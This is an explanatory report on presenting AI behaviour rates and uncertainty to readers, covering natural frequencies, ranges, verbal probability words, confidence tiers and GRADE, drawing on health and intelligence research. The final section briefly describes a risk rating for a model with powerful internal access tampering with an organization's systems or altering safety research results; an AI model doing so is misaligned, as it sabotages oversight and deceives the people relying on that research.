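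Relative differences such as "half as many errors" make a change seem larger than the absolute rates do. Benda and colleagues grade the evidence for this effect on perceived effectiveness as strong, although it comes from only two findings. A company announcing an improvement has a reason to choose the relative figure, and so does a critic describing a small increase. Giving both absolute rates lets readers check either claim. A writer could also describe a fall from 4 to 2 errors in 1,000 answers as "one error avoided for every 500 answers". In experiments, however, people gave fewer correct answers when shown medicine's equivalent, the number of patients who need treatment for one of them to benefit.

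When a change makes things worse, the writer must also choose whether to report two totals or a starting rate and an increase. Suppose an update raises severe cases from 8 to 11 in 10,000. Health studies provide moderate evidence that people worry less about "3 more, on top of 8" than about "11 compared with 8". Stating the increase separately explains the update's effect better, because it keeps readers from blaming the update for all 11 cases. Someone deciding whether to use the product at all needs the total of 11 in 10,000.

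### Counting errors or counting successes

A test that finds 14 wrong or outdated answers in every 100 also finds 86 without those faults, and a writer can lead with either number. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people think a good outcome is more likely when the text gives the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, and all 11 findings agreed. For bad outcomes, four of eight findings showed that stating the chance of harm made the harm seem more likely, and the other four showed no effect. They also found strong evidence that people are more willing to choose a treatment described by its survival rate, and less willing to accept one described by the share of patients who suffer side effects.

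Buljan and colleagues again found no effect. They gave 91 first-year medical students summaries saying either that a treatment worked for 4 out of 10 people or that it failed for 6 out of 10. The two groups barely differed in how effective they thought the treatment was, whether they would use it, or how much they understood. These students were unusually good with numbers, scoring a median of five out of five on the study's numeracy test, and could probably convert one version into the other easily. It would be risky to assume that all chatbot users can do the same.

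Reporting how many AI conversations or answers did not have a given problem can be inaccurate as well as flattering. About 9,992 in 10,000 Claude.ai conversations did not get a severe rating for reality distortion, but about 41 of those were rated moderate, so it would be false to say that all 9,992 were fine. Similarly, an answer about voting that contains no wrong or outdated fact may still be incomplete. Any description of the larger group should cover only what the testers established.

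It is usually better to compare systems by their errors. Two assistants that answer 98% and 99% of questions correctly look nearly identical, but the first makes twice as many mistakes. In one highly credible medical finding, people picked the better treatment more often when they saw the percentages of patients who died than when they saw only the percentages who survived. Showing both percentages also helped.

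### Adding a range

Many communicators worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in four online experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

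The table shows how far each addition moved people's answers compared with the estimate alone, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | up 0.45 | up 1.17 |
| Trust in the number | down 0.17, not statistically significant | down 0.75 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | no detectable change | down 0.28 |

People noticed the range, but it reduced their trust only a little. The caveat made the number seem much more uncertain and clearly reduced trust in it. The caveat's effect on trust in the writers is less certain, because that effect did not recur in the second experiment.

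The field experiment took place in October 2019, when new UK labour market figures came out. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the best results came from calling the figure an estimate and giving the range beside it, as in "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7%–4.1%)". Readers understood that the number was uncertain and lost little or no trust in the data, its producers or the journalists.

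In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. This wide range reduced trust in the number only slightly and did not change trust in its source. A second experiment with 2,309 people in the UK found similarly small effects for projected deaths. Caveats without numbers could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

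The range in these experiments gave readers information about how far off the estimate might be, while the caveat gave almost none, so the results don't show that numbers are safer than words in general. A sentence that explained the source of the error, such as "the detector may miss up to half of real cases", might work differently, but these comparisons did not test one.

Older research was also less reassuring. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes studies of environmental risk in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust in the information. Ancker and colleagues found too few health studies to say whether showing uncertainty affects trust, but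 their review excluded research outside health, such as experiments on unemployment figures.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. A more worrying result for AI reports is that the width had no statistically significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Participants had nothing to compare the range with, and may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide or narrow.

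For the Claude.ai finding, the sampling interval alone is about 7 to 8 in 10,000. Plausible detector errors could widen it to roughly 3 to 15 in 10,000. If readers respond mainly to the presence of a range, both ranges will leave them with much the same impression, even though the second reflects much less certainty. A notice should therefore explain what a wide range means, for example "the true rate could be less than half of this or nearly double". It should also list the errors the range leaves out.

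Preserving trust isn't always the right goal. Readers should trust a rate less if the team checked its detector on only 50 conversations than if it checked thousands. The first experiment also attributed its figures to an unnamed official report. Readers may trust a company less than that when it publishes an uncertain number about its own product, and these studies cannot show how much less.

A range is harder to show in an icon array, because some of the icons are neither clearly affected nor clearly unaffected. In *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021) randomly assigned 1,300 UK residents to four versions of a fictional genetic report that gave cancer risks as ranges, such as "2 to 5 out of 8 women". One version had text only. The other three added a row of eight icons and marked the uncertain ones with an intermediate grey,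 a gradual fade or a pair of arrows.

Format had no overall effect on whether people understood the main messages. Taken together, the three pictures conveyed the messages about breast cancer slightly better than text alone. They also helped people remember the amount of risk, but the two differences explained only about 0.3% and 1.9% of the variation in scores. People who had not completed upper secondary education may have benefited most. The simplest marking is therefore good enough, and a team without room for a picture loses little. The trial is less useful for rare behaviours, because even the ordinary risk of ovarian cancer came to less than one icon out of eight, and the researchers had to draw a fraction of an icon.

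### Which standard advice has support

In 2021 the International Patient Decision Aids Standards Collaboration published two papers with 35 recommendations on presenting probabilities to patients. One of them, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, drew on nine experts from five countries. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues checked all 35 recommendations against the Making Numbers Meaningful findings.

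There is strong support for advising writers to use graphics that show the whole group, keep denominators consistent, and avoid "1 in x", relative risks and words such as "rare" where these would exaggerate a probability or an effect. Nothing in the reviews contradicted any of the 35 recommendations, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zikmund-Fisher was also one of the nine experts and the two projects probably relied on many of the same experiments.

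The evidence is weaker for putting a number in context and for attaching labels such as "normal" or "high". Of 15 findings on showing the population average beside a person's own risk, seven showed a change in perceptions or feelings and seven showed no detectable change. So a developer who adds "the average for other assistants is 12 in 10,000" can't predict whether readers will find 8 in 10,000 more reassuring. Labels may amplify reactions in either direction, but the evidence for that is weak. Both projects also conclude that ways of showing uncertainty and interactive displays need more research.

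### A default format and when to depart from it

For most notices to users, a sensible default is a whole number of cases out of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, with the group, the period and the source of the judgement in the same sentence:

> In one week of December 2025, an AI detector rated about 8 in every 10,000 Claude.ai conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. It did not rate the other 9,992 as severe.

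If the team has validated its detector well enough to calculate a range that includes detector error, it should add that range, using the same denominator as the estimate, as in "an estimated 8 in 10,000 (between 3 and 15)". If it has only a sampling interval, it should leave the interval out and state the larger uncertainty, for example "we have not measured how often the detector is wrong about severe cases". The experiments on caveats suggest that this may make readers trust the number somewhat less, but the narrow interval would make them trust it more than the evidence justifies.

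For rates of 1% or more, a whole-number percentage works as well as the default, especially in a table where "in 100" would appear in every cell. An icon array of 100 is also practical at these rates, and is worth adding when readers need to remember the figure or may have trouble with numbers.

"1 in x" is reasonable when the rate is already circulating in that form. If the news has reported "1 in 1,300", a notice can mention that figure once so readers recognize it, then use "8 in 10,000" for any comparison. Making a warning more persuasive is a poor reason to use "1 in x", because the format would work equally well for a warning that deserved less attention.

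A regulator deciding how many staff to assign to a problem needs the daily total as well as the rate. A buyer comparing several products needs error rates with the same denominator and the differences between them worked out, perhaps in a bar chart with the numbers printed on the bars. Someone whose own conversation has set off a detector needs natural frequencies, which show how many flagged conversations are real cases, because they cannot tell from the overall rate whether theirs is one.

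## Choosing words for how likely something is

A notice can avoid numbers by calling a behaviour "rare" or an answer "likely" to be wrong. Researchers call these words verbal probabilities. They are easy to write and read, but two readers may take the same word to mean very different numbers, and neither number may be close to what the writer meant.

### How researchers find out what a word means

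Most studies that map phrases to probabilities give people a phrase and ask for a number. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker called something "likely", "doubtful" and so on. Participants chose the probability they thought the speaker had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. Asking about the speaker's belief helps keep participants' own opinions out of the answer. Some studies also ask for the lowest and highest number the phrase could mean, which shows how vague the phrase is to each reader as well as how much readers disagree.

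Other studies give people a number and ask for a phrase. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* (van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke, 2022) describes evidence that people don't switch phrases at a sharp threshold. Each phrase has typical values, and people gradually use it less as the probability moves away from those values.

A notice involves both steps, because its writer turns a number into a word and its readers turn the word back into a number.

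Research on how people interpret probability words began at the CIA in the 1960s with Sherman Kent, who wanted intelligence reports to convey probabilities more consistently. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes a CIA study in which aircraft pilots disagreed widely about what these words meant, even though they were a small group of similar people.

### What "rare" and "common" mean to readers

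The main review for health information is Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. It covers 145 terms from 33 studies of lay people, but only 19 terms appeared in three or more studies. The table compares some of its results with the meanings that European Commission guidelines give to words on drug labels.

| Word | Pooled average | Range of study averages | Range of individual answers | Meaning on European drug labels |
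|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% | 0.01–0.1% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 13–23% | 0–90% | 0.1–1% |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% | 1–10% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | not available | none |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% | none |

The individual ranges come from only four studies and include the most extreme answers, so they exaggerate ordinary disagreement. But the averages are also far from the official meanings. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% gave a number outside the official range for the word they had read, and they made more errors with the rarer categories.

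Part of the problem is that people overestimate small risks even when they see numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18.0% on average, while those who read the numerical equivalent put it at 2.1%. Both averages were far above the official ceiling of 0.1% for "rare", but the average for the word was more than eight times as high as the average for the number.

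It is less clear how much these inflated estimates affect people's expectations for themselves. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found that people expected more side effects after reading verbal descriptions than numbers. But *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, a survey in England, found that the numbers people attached to the words had little or no effect on whether they expected side effects themselves. Someone who says "rare" means 10% may not feel that they face a 10% risk.

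*Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of research on written health information, found that verbal descriptions of side effects influenced hypothetical decisions about taking a drug more than numbers did.

In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues examined, most patients also said they preferred numbers, either alone or with words. This preference may depend on education. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients with only primary schooling or no formal education showed practically no preference between the formats offered.

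### Calling a 1-in-1,300 behaviour "rare"

A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 0.08%, so a developer following the drug-label scheme would be right to call severe reality distortion potential "rare". If readers of AI notices interpret the word as patients do, they will estimate the rate at about 10% on average, which is about 130 times too high. A person who has 300 conversations a year would then expect about 30 to be affected. At the measured rate, the average would be about one every four years, assuming the risk is the same in every conversation.

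Patients would probably not have chosen that word. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, most described a frequency of 1 in 200 as "common" and 1 in 4,000 as "uncommon", while drug labels use "uncommon" and "rare". A rate of 1 in 1,300 falls between the two, so many readers who saw the number might call it "uncommon" rather than "rare", and some might call it "common".

The word "rare" also hides important differences. Under the drug-label scheme, it covers all three kinds of severe distortion potential in the Claude.ai study, although the most common kind is more than four times as frequent as the least common. Readers also can't tell from the word whether it refers to conversations or users.

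These findings all come from medicine. People may use "rare" differently for software faults, and no study cited here has asked people what number they attach to the word in an AI notice. But a writer would need evidence of a very large difference before relying on "rare" alone for something that happens less than once in 1,000 conversations.

### Severity, context and direction

People can attach different numbers to the same word depending on the event it describes. Andreadis and colleagues report that participants put a "rare" severe event at 10.1% and a "rare" mild one at 14.1%. For "common", the figures were 43.1% and 50.5%. These differences are modest and come from only three studies per combination, but "rarely flatters users" and "rarely confirms a delusion" may therefore convey different rates.

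Training does not remove the effect of context. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which weather forecasters, who learn to match particular phrases to particular numbers, varied as much as other people when the context changed. Social pressure can also affect the writer's choice of words. Andreadis and colleagues mention a study in which polite speakers conveyed smaller risks than less polite ones, and a company has good reason to be polite when writing to its customers.

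Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also direct attention to opposite outcomes. "There is a chance that this answer is wrong" makes readers think of reasons it might be wrong, while "It is doubtful that this answer is wrong" makes them think of reasons it might be right. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability, so a writer who chose one over the other would in effect be making a recommendation without changing the estimate.

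People also disagree more about the meaning of negative words such as "unlikely" than of positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' own experiment, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". One possible reason is that people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, so they get less practice at judging what "unlikely" means.

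### Official vocabularies

Some organizations try to solve the problem by defining the words they use for likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a scale for its reports. American intelligence analysts use one from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

| Position on the scale | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | exceptionally unlikely: under 1% | almost no chance: 1–5% |
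| | very unlikely: under 10% | very unlikely: 5–20% |
| | unlikely: under 33% | unlikely: 20–45% |
| Middle | about as likely as not: 33–66% | roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| | likely: over 66% | likely: 55–80% |
| | very likely: over 90% | very likely: 80–95% |
| Highest | virtually certain: over 99% | almost certain: 95–99% |

The IPCC also uses "more likely than not" for anything over 50%. Its categories overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers may assume "likely" stops where "very likely" begins, although the IPCC's range for "likely" runs up to 100%. The ICD 203 ranges don't overlap, but an event with a 60% probability is "likely" in an American intelligence report and not in an IPCC one. NATO defines "likely" as 60–90%.

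These scales suit some AI findings better than others. The probability that a flag is correct may well be 30% or 75%, a range for which the scales offer several words. The rate of a behaviour, however, is often far below 1%. The IPCC has one term for every probability below 1%, and the lowest ICD 203 category starts at 1%. Drug labels divide low rates more finely, but they use the words that readers misjudge most.

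### Do readers use the definitions?

A scale works only if readers know what its words mean, and most organizations put the definitions in a separate table. Wintle and colleagues report that when Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports with a link to the definitions, participants clicked it only about one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues tested different ways of presenting probability words on 924 people, using eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. Another had a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers meant.

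The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a participant's range and the official one by the total span of both. For example, if a participant says "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges overlap by 10 points out of a total span of 19, so the agreement is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
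|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the participants given a link to the table opened it, and fewer than half of those given the hover feature reported using it. Overlap was somewhat higher among those who opened the table (44%) or reported using the hover feature (49%), but still well below the result for brackets. An AI developer that defines "rare" in a linked glossary should therefore expect most readers to interpret the word in their own way.

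If readers rely mostly on the numbers in brackets, the word may be unnecessary. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested words, numerical ranges, and the two combined on 1,202 participants. Everyone first saw NATO's list of terms, in most cases with the ranges. They then read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast said, for example, that it was "likely" that half would survive, or that there was a 60–90% chance of this.

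Ranges alone produced as much agreement with the NATO scale as words with ranges, and both produced more than words alone. With words alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, even though participants had seen the list moments earlier. About 11% of that group answered 50% and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't translate a verbal probability into a number. The scenario's forecast about "half" of the civilians may have made the problem worse by leading readers to think of 50%.

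Numbers did well in both experiments partly because participants who saw "60–90%" could copy the range into their answers, which is easier than using it to make a decision. Still, the results show that readers often misjudge the probability a word is meant to convey.

Adding a word to a number can even mislead readers. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when they read "common" as well. The drug-label words may be especially misleading because their official meanings are so far from their ordinary ones. "Likely (60–90%)" is less of a problem, since most people already read "likely" as about 70%.

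### The case for words

Many experts still prefer words, partly because their evidence is imprecise. If a team has reviewed a few dozen conversations and has only a rough idea of the rate, "0.08%" would make the estimate look more precise than it is. Mandel and Irwin reply that a number doesn't have to be precise. A range such as "somewhere between 1 and 20 in 10,000" lets readers see how vague the estimate is.

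A better argument for words is that they come more naturally to writers. In one study, 99.9% of the probability forecasts in tweets from the US National Weather Service were verbal. Mandel and Irwin accept that they can't recommend against words where ease matters more than transparency. In those cases, a fixed scale may at least keep writers from using the vaguest expressions. But the writer's convenience is a weak reason to use words in a notice that a developer writes once and millions of people may read. Research also suggests that people tend to prefer words when giving a probability and numbers when receiving one.

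Readers who struggle with numbers also struggle to interpret likelihood words as officially defined. In both Wintle and colleagues' experiment and Mandel and Irwin's, less numerate participants' interpretations agreed less with the official scale. Communicators who use these words because they think many readers can't handle numbers therefore don't spare those readers the difficulty.

Words also appeal to organizations because they are hard to prove wrong. If a company calls a behaviour "rare" and outside testers find it in 1% of conversations, the company can say that 1% is rare. If the company had said "about 8 in 10,000", the testers could check that figure against their own.

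Sometimes a team doesn't know how often a behaviour happens. If it has found three cases through user complaints, for example, calling the behaviour "rare" would imply a rate it hasn't measured. It can report what it found: "Users have sent us three examples, and we have not measured how often this happens." Words such as "low confidence" can't replace the missing rate, because they belong on a separate scale for certainty of evidence.

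Experts can also become less resistant to numbers with practice. Wintle and colleagues mention a Canadian intelligence unit that, from 2004 to 2011, put a score out of ten beside its verbal probabilities, as in "very unlikely (1/10)".

### When an AI system chooses or reads the word

People increasingly use AI systems to draft and summarize reports, so a model may choose the word that describes likelihood in a notice, or replace a number with a word when shortening someone else's text. The meaning can also change at this step.

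*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; later published in *npj Complexity*) compared the probabilities that models assigned to 17 phrases with those given by 123 people in a survey. GPT-4's median answer differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain" and "about even". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article about the published study, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% probability while a human reader assumes about 65%. If such a model wrote that a flagged answer was "likely" to be wrong, the reader would trust the answer more than the model's estimate justified.

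Models newer than GPT-4 also differ from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

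The models read both "unlikely" and "likely" too high. When they gave only a number, the shift was about two percentage points larger for negative words, though Petridis and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive rather than established. Their human figures come from much older studies, so part of the gap may reflect changes in how people use the words.

The averages for pairs of opposites show the size of the gap more clearly. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and the models' add up to about 96%, so the models were roughly five points higher per word. People differ from each other by much more than that. Their answers for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, so many readers would still get the wrong number from a model that matched the human average exactly.

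Whether a model understates or overstates a risk depends on its task. If it writes "unlikely" for a 25% chance, readers may think of 20% and underestimate the risk. A model that converts "unlikely" in a report into a percentage may overstate the risk.

Petridis and colleagues also tested models' consistency by giving them a probability, asking for a matching word, and then asking separately what number the word meant. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, but about 27 for GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model. Answering 50% every time would have given an average error of 25. A developer that uses a small, cheap model to summarize safety findings could therefore lose most of the information in a probability.

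A model's existing beliefs can distort its summaries too. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, ChatGPT wrote of a "possible link". Many readers would welcome both changes, but neither headline reported the level of confidence in its passage. In the wider experiments, prior knowledge affected how models interpreted probability words much more than it affected how people did. A model that summarizes a finding about AI behaviour could strengthen or weaken it in the same way.

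The same difficulty affects hedges in chatbot answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the average values people assign to 115 expressions and used them to predict whether models' answers were correct. These predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but were worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of mathematics problems. What people understand by a word is therefore an unreliable guide to how often a model is right when it uses that word.

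*When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon, 2026) reports Kejriwal's advice that AI systems should ask what a vague term means or show how they interpret it. A simpler precaution for a written notice is to put the number in the same sentence as the finding, tell any model that edits the text to keep the number, and check afterwards that it is still there. The developer can't control the summaries that readers get from their own models, but those models are less likely to have to guess a number if the notice gives one.

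### A small vocabulary with its numbers

The table lists proposed words for AI notices. It includes a word only if people's average reading of it is reasonably close to the intended probability. These readings come from the pooled averages in Andreadis and colleagues and, for "likely" and "unlikely", also from the answers that Wintle and colleagues collected without any context. Nobody has tested these bands on readers of AI notices.

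| Word | Use for estimates of | Average reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 10–30% | 18–22% | "This answer is unlikely to be wrong (about a 20% chance)." |
| Likely | 65–80% | 72–75% | "This answer is likely to be wrong (about a 75% chance)." |
| Very likely | above 80%, up to 90% | 84% | "This answer is very likely to be wrong (about an 85% chance)." |
| No word | anything else | | "An AI detector gave a severe rating to about 8 in every 10,000 conversations." |

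The gaps between the bands are deliberate. Since every sentence contains a number, an estimate of 40% doesn't need a word, and omitting the word avoids an argument about whether 40% is "unlikely". The brackets contain the estimate for the case, not the band that defines the word. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may mistake a defining range such as "60–90%" for the uncertainty around the estimate. A team that has calculated an uncertainty range can add it after the estimate.

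All three examples state the chance that the answer is wrong. Switching between "likely to be wrong" and "unlikely to be right" would draw readers' attention to different outcomes and make notices harder to compare.

"Rare", "uncommon" and "common" are missing because readers' estimates of what these words mean are so far from the rates the words would describe. If a regulator or a house style requires "rare", the notice should include the number, as in "rare (about 8 in every 10,000 conversations)". This is much better than using the word alone, but Knapp and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers will still think the behaviour is more frequent than if they had seen only the number.

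## Sorting findings into confidence tiers and grades

A developer or tester can also report findings using ordered categories. A confidence tier, such as low, moderate or high, indicates how certain the evidence is. A tester gives a grade to a whole product based on its measured behaviour.

Categories save readers work. A school choosing an assistant can rule out everything below "Good" without comparing error rates, and a regulator can base a rule on a tier. Tiers can also sum up qualities that have no natural unit, such as how thoroughly a team checked its detector.

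However, tiers don't show readers how far apart results are. Readers know that "low" is higher than "very low", but not whether it means twice the risk or a hundred times. More seriously, a single word may mix how likely something is with how certain the evidence is, and a category hides how close a result is to the next one.

### Separate scales for likelihood and certainty

"Low confidence that the assistant misleads users" could mean that the assistant probably doesn't mislead them, or that nobody has looked closely. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical reviewers have all faced this problem, and each group has its own scale for rating certainty.

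Besides its words for likelihood, the IPCC has five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". It chooses a level by judging how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much it agrees (low, medium or high). Several good studies that contradict each other would be robust evidence with low agreement. A single weak study would be limited evidence, and more research might settle the matter quickly.

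American intelligence analysts rate their confidence in a judgement by the quality of their sources and reasoning. Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids them to state their confidence level and an event's likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may not write "We have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely", but can write "An attack is unlikely. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because it rests on two sources." AI developers could easily adopt this rule.

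Medicine has the most detailed system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which sorts the certainty of evidence into high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, and occasionally raise it, for example when an effect is very large. They rate each outcome separately, so the same drug may have high-certainty evidence on strokes and low-certainty evidence on side effects.

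GRADE was designed for evidence about treatments, but its five reasons for lowering a rating also apply fairly well to findings from AI detectors. The table applies them to the finding that about 8 in 10,000 Claude.ai conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

| Reason to lower certainty | Usual meaning in medicine | The Claude.ai finding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the study | Serious: the team compared the detector with one person's ratings of 50 conversations and gave no error rates for severe cases |
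| Indirectness | The study covered different people, treatments or outcomes | Serious if readers want to know about actual harm or about newer models |
| Imprecision | A wide interval | Minor: sampling error alone gives about 7 to 8 in 10,000 |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree | Unknown without a comparable second study |
| Publication bias | Unwelcome results stay unpublished | Possible, since Anthropic was studying its own product, though this result was hardly flattering |

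On this reading, the exact figure of 8 in 10,000 deserves a rating of "low". The less precise claim that the rate is below 1 in 100 can deserve a higher rating. The same study supports it much better, because the detector would have to miss more than nine in ten severe cases for the true rate to reach 1 in 100. Each claim should therefore get its own tier, since a notice that labels a whole study "low confidence" hides which of its claims are fairly secure.

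### What readers make of a certainty rating

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested whether the public understands such ratings. They ran parallel online trials in the United States and Norway in spring 2023. Adults who did not regularly wear glasses read a summary of a real study suggesting that wearing glasses may slightly reduce the chance of catching COVID-19. Some summaries described the certainty of the evidence with GRADE's wording and symbols, others used plain language such as "not very confident", and the rest did not state the certainty explicitly. Half of the versions also showed a margin of error.

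The researchers analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians. One of the main questions, with four possible answers, was how sure participants were about the effect of glasses. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure", and the table shows how many chose it.

| Statement about certainty | US, no margin of error | US, margin of error | Norway, no margin of error | Norway, margin of error |
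|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |
| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |

When no margin of error was given, plain language worked best in both countries. Across the combined trials, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.9). GRADE's wording seemed to help in the United States, though chance could explain that result, and it made no difference in Norway. Even with the best version, nearly half of the Norwegian participants and more than 60% of the American participants answered incorrectly, on a question where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

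Participants did better on an easier question, which asked whether they agreed that not enough was known to be sure about the effects of glasses. In the United States, 67% agreed without reading a statement about certainty, 80% after reading GRADE's wording and 89% after reading plain language. In Norway, 81% agreed without any statement, which left little room for improvement. Many readers can evidently learn that the evidence is weak without learning how weak it is, so most of them may miss the distinctions in a scale with four or five levels.

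Showing the margin of error had a mixed effect. About 27% of those who saw it understood that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the chance of infection, compared with 2% of those who didn't see it. When the margin appeared alongside plain language, fewer people judged the overall certainty correctly, because more of them chose "very unsure". Holst and colleagues suggest that these readers saw two reasons for doubt instead of one, as well as an effect that was already small.

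An AI notice that gives both a range and a confidence tier could have the same result. Its writer can reduce the danger by explaining how the two relate, for example by saying, "The range accounts for chance in which conversations we sampled. It does not account for our main doubt, which is about the detector." Nobody in these trials saw an explanation like that, so it needs testing.

Hardly any wording helped participants understand how certain the evidence about harms was. Only 14% of Norwegians and 31% of Americans answered that question correctly. The summaries described the evidence as moderately certain without explaining why, and the Norwegian translation also left out that the feared injuries would come from reduced vision. Many participants may have found it implausible that glasses could hurt anyone. Explaining the rating might have helped them more than rewording it.

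The trials have weaknesses. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the American participants, some for failing attention checks. "How sure are you?" measures a person's opinion as well as their understanding of the summary, so a sceptic who understood every word could still have given the "wrong" answer. And few people had strong feelings about glasses and COVID-19 in 2023, whereas many do about a chatbot they talk to every day.

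Readers tend to treat evidence as good when they aren't told how certain it is. In two randomized trials summarized by Holst and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed people an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19. People who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less, thought eye protection less effective and were less inclined to use it. Those who read that the evidence was of high quality responded much like those who saw no rating. The differences were small, but a company with weak evidence can still benefit from not disclosing its quality.

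In both sets of trials, doubt about the evidence made people less keen on a protective measure. With an AI system, the same doubt could weaken a warning. A developer that publishes an embarrassing rate and calls the evidence "low certainty" may lead users to dismiss it, even though the true rate could just as well be higher. The statement about certainty should therefore name the direction of the likely error where the team knows it:

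> An AI detector rated about 8 in every 10,000 conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. We are not very confident in this figure, because we checked the detector against only 50 conversations that a person had rated. The true rate could be higher or lower.

### One word for both: Anthropic's misalignment rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows the problem with using one category to express both likelihood and certainty. It covers catastrophic risks, not flattery or wrong election dates, but a rating of everyday behaviour could go wrong in the same way. One of its ratings concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with powerful access inside an organization might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

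Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its February report and raised the rating to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's explanation. The company pointed to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

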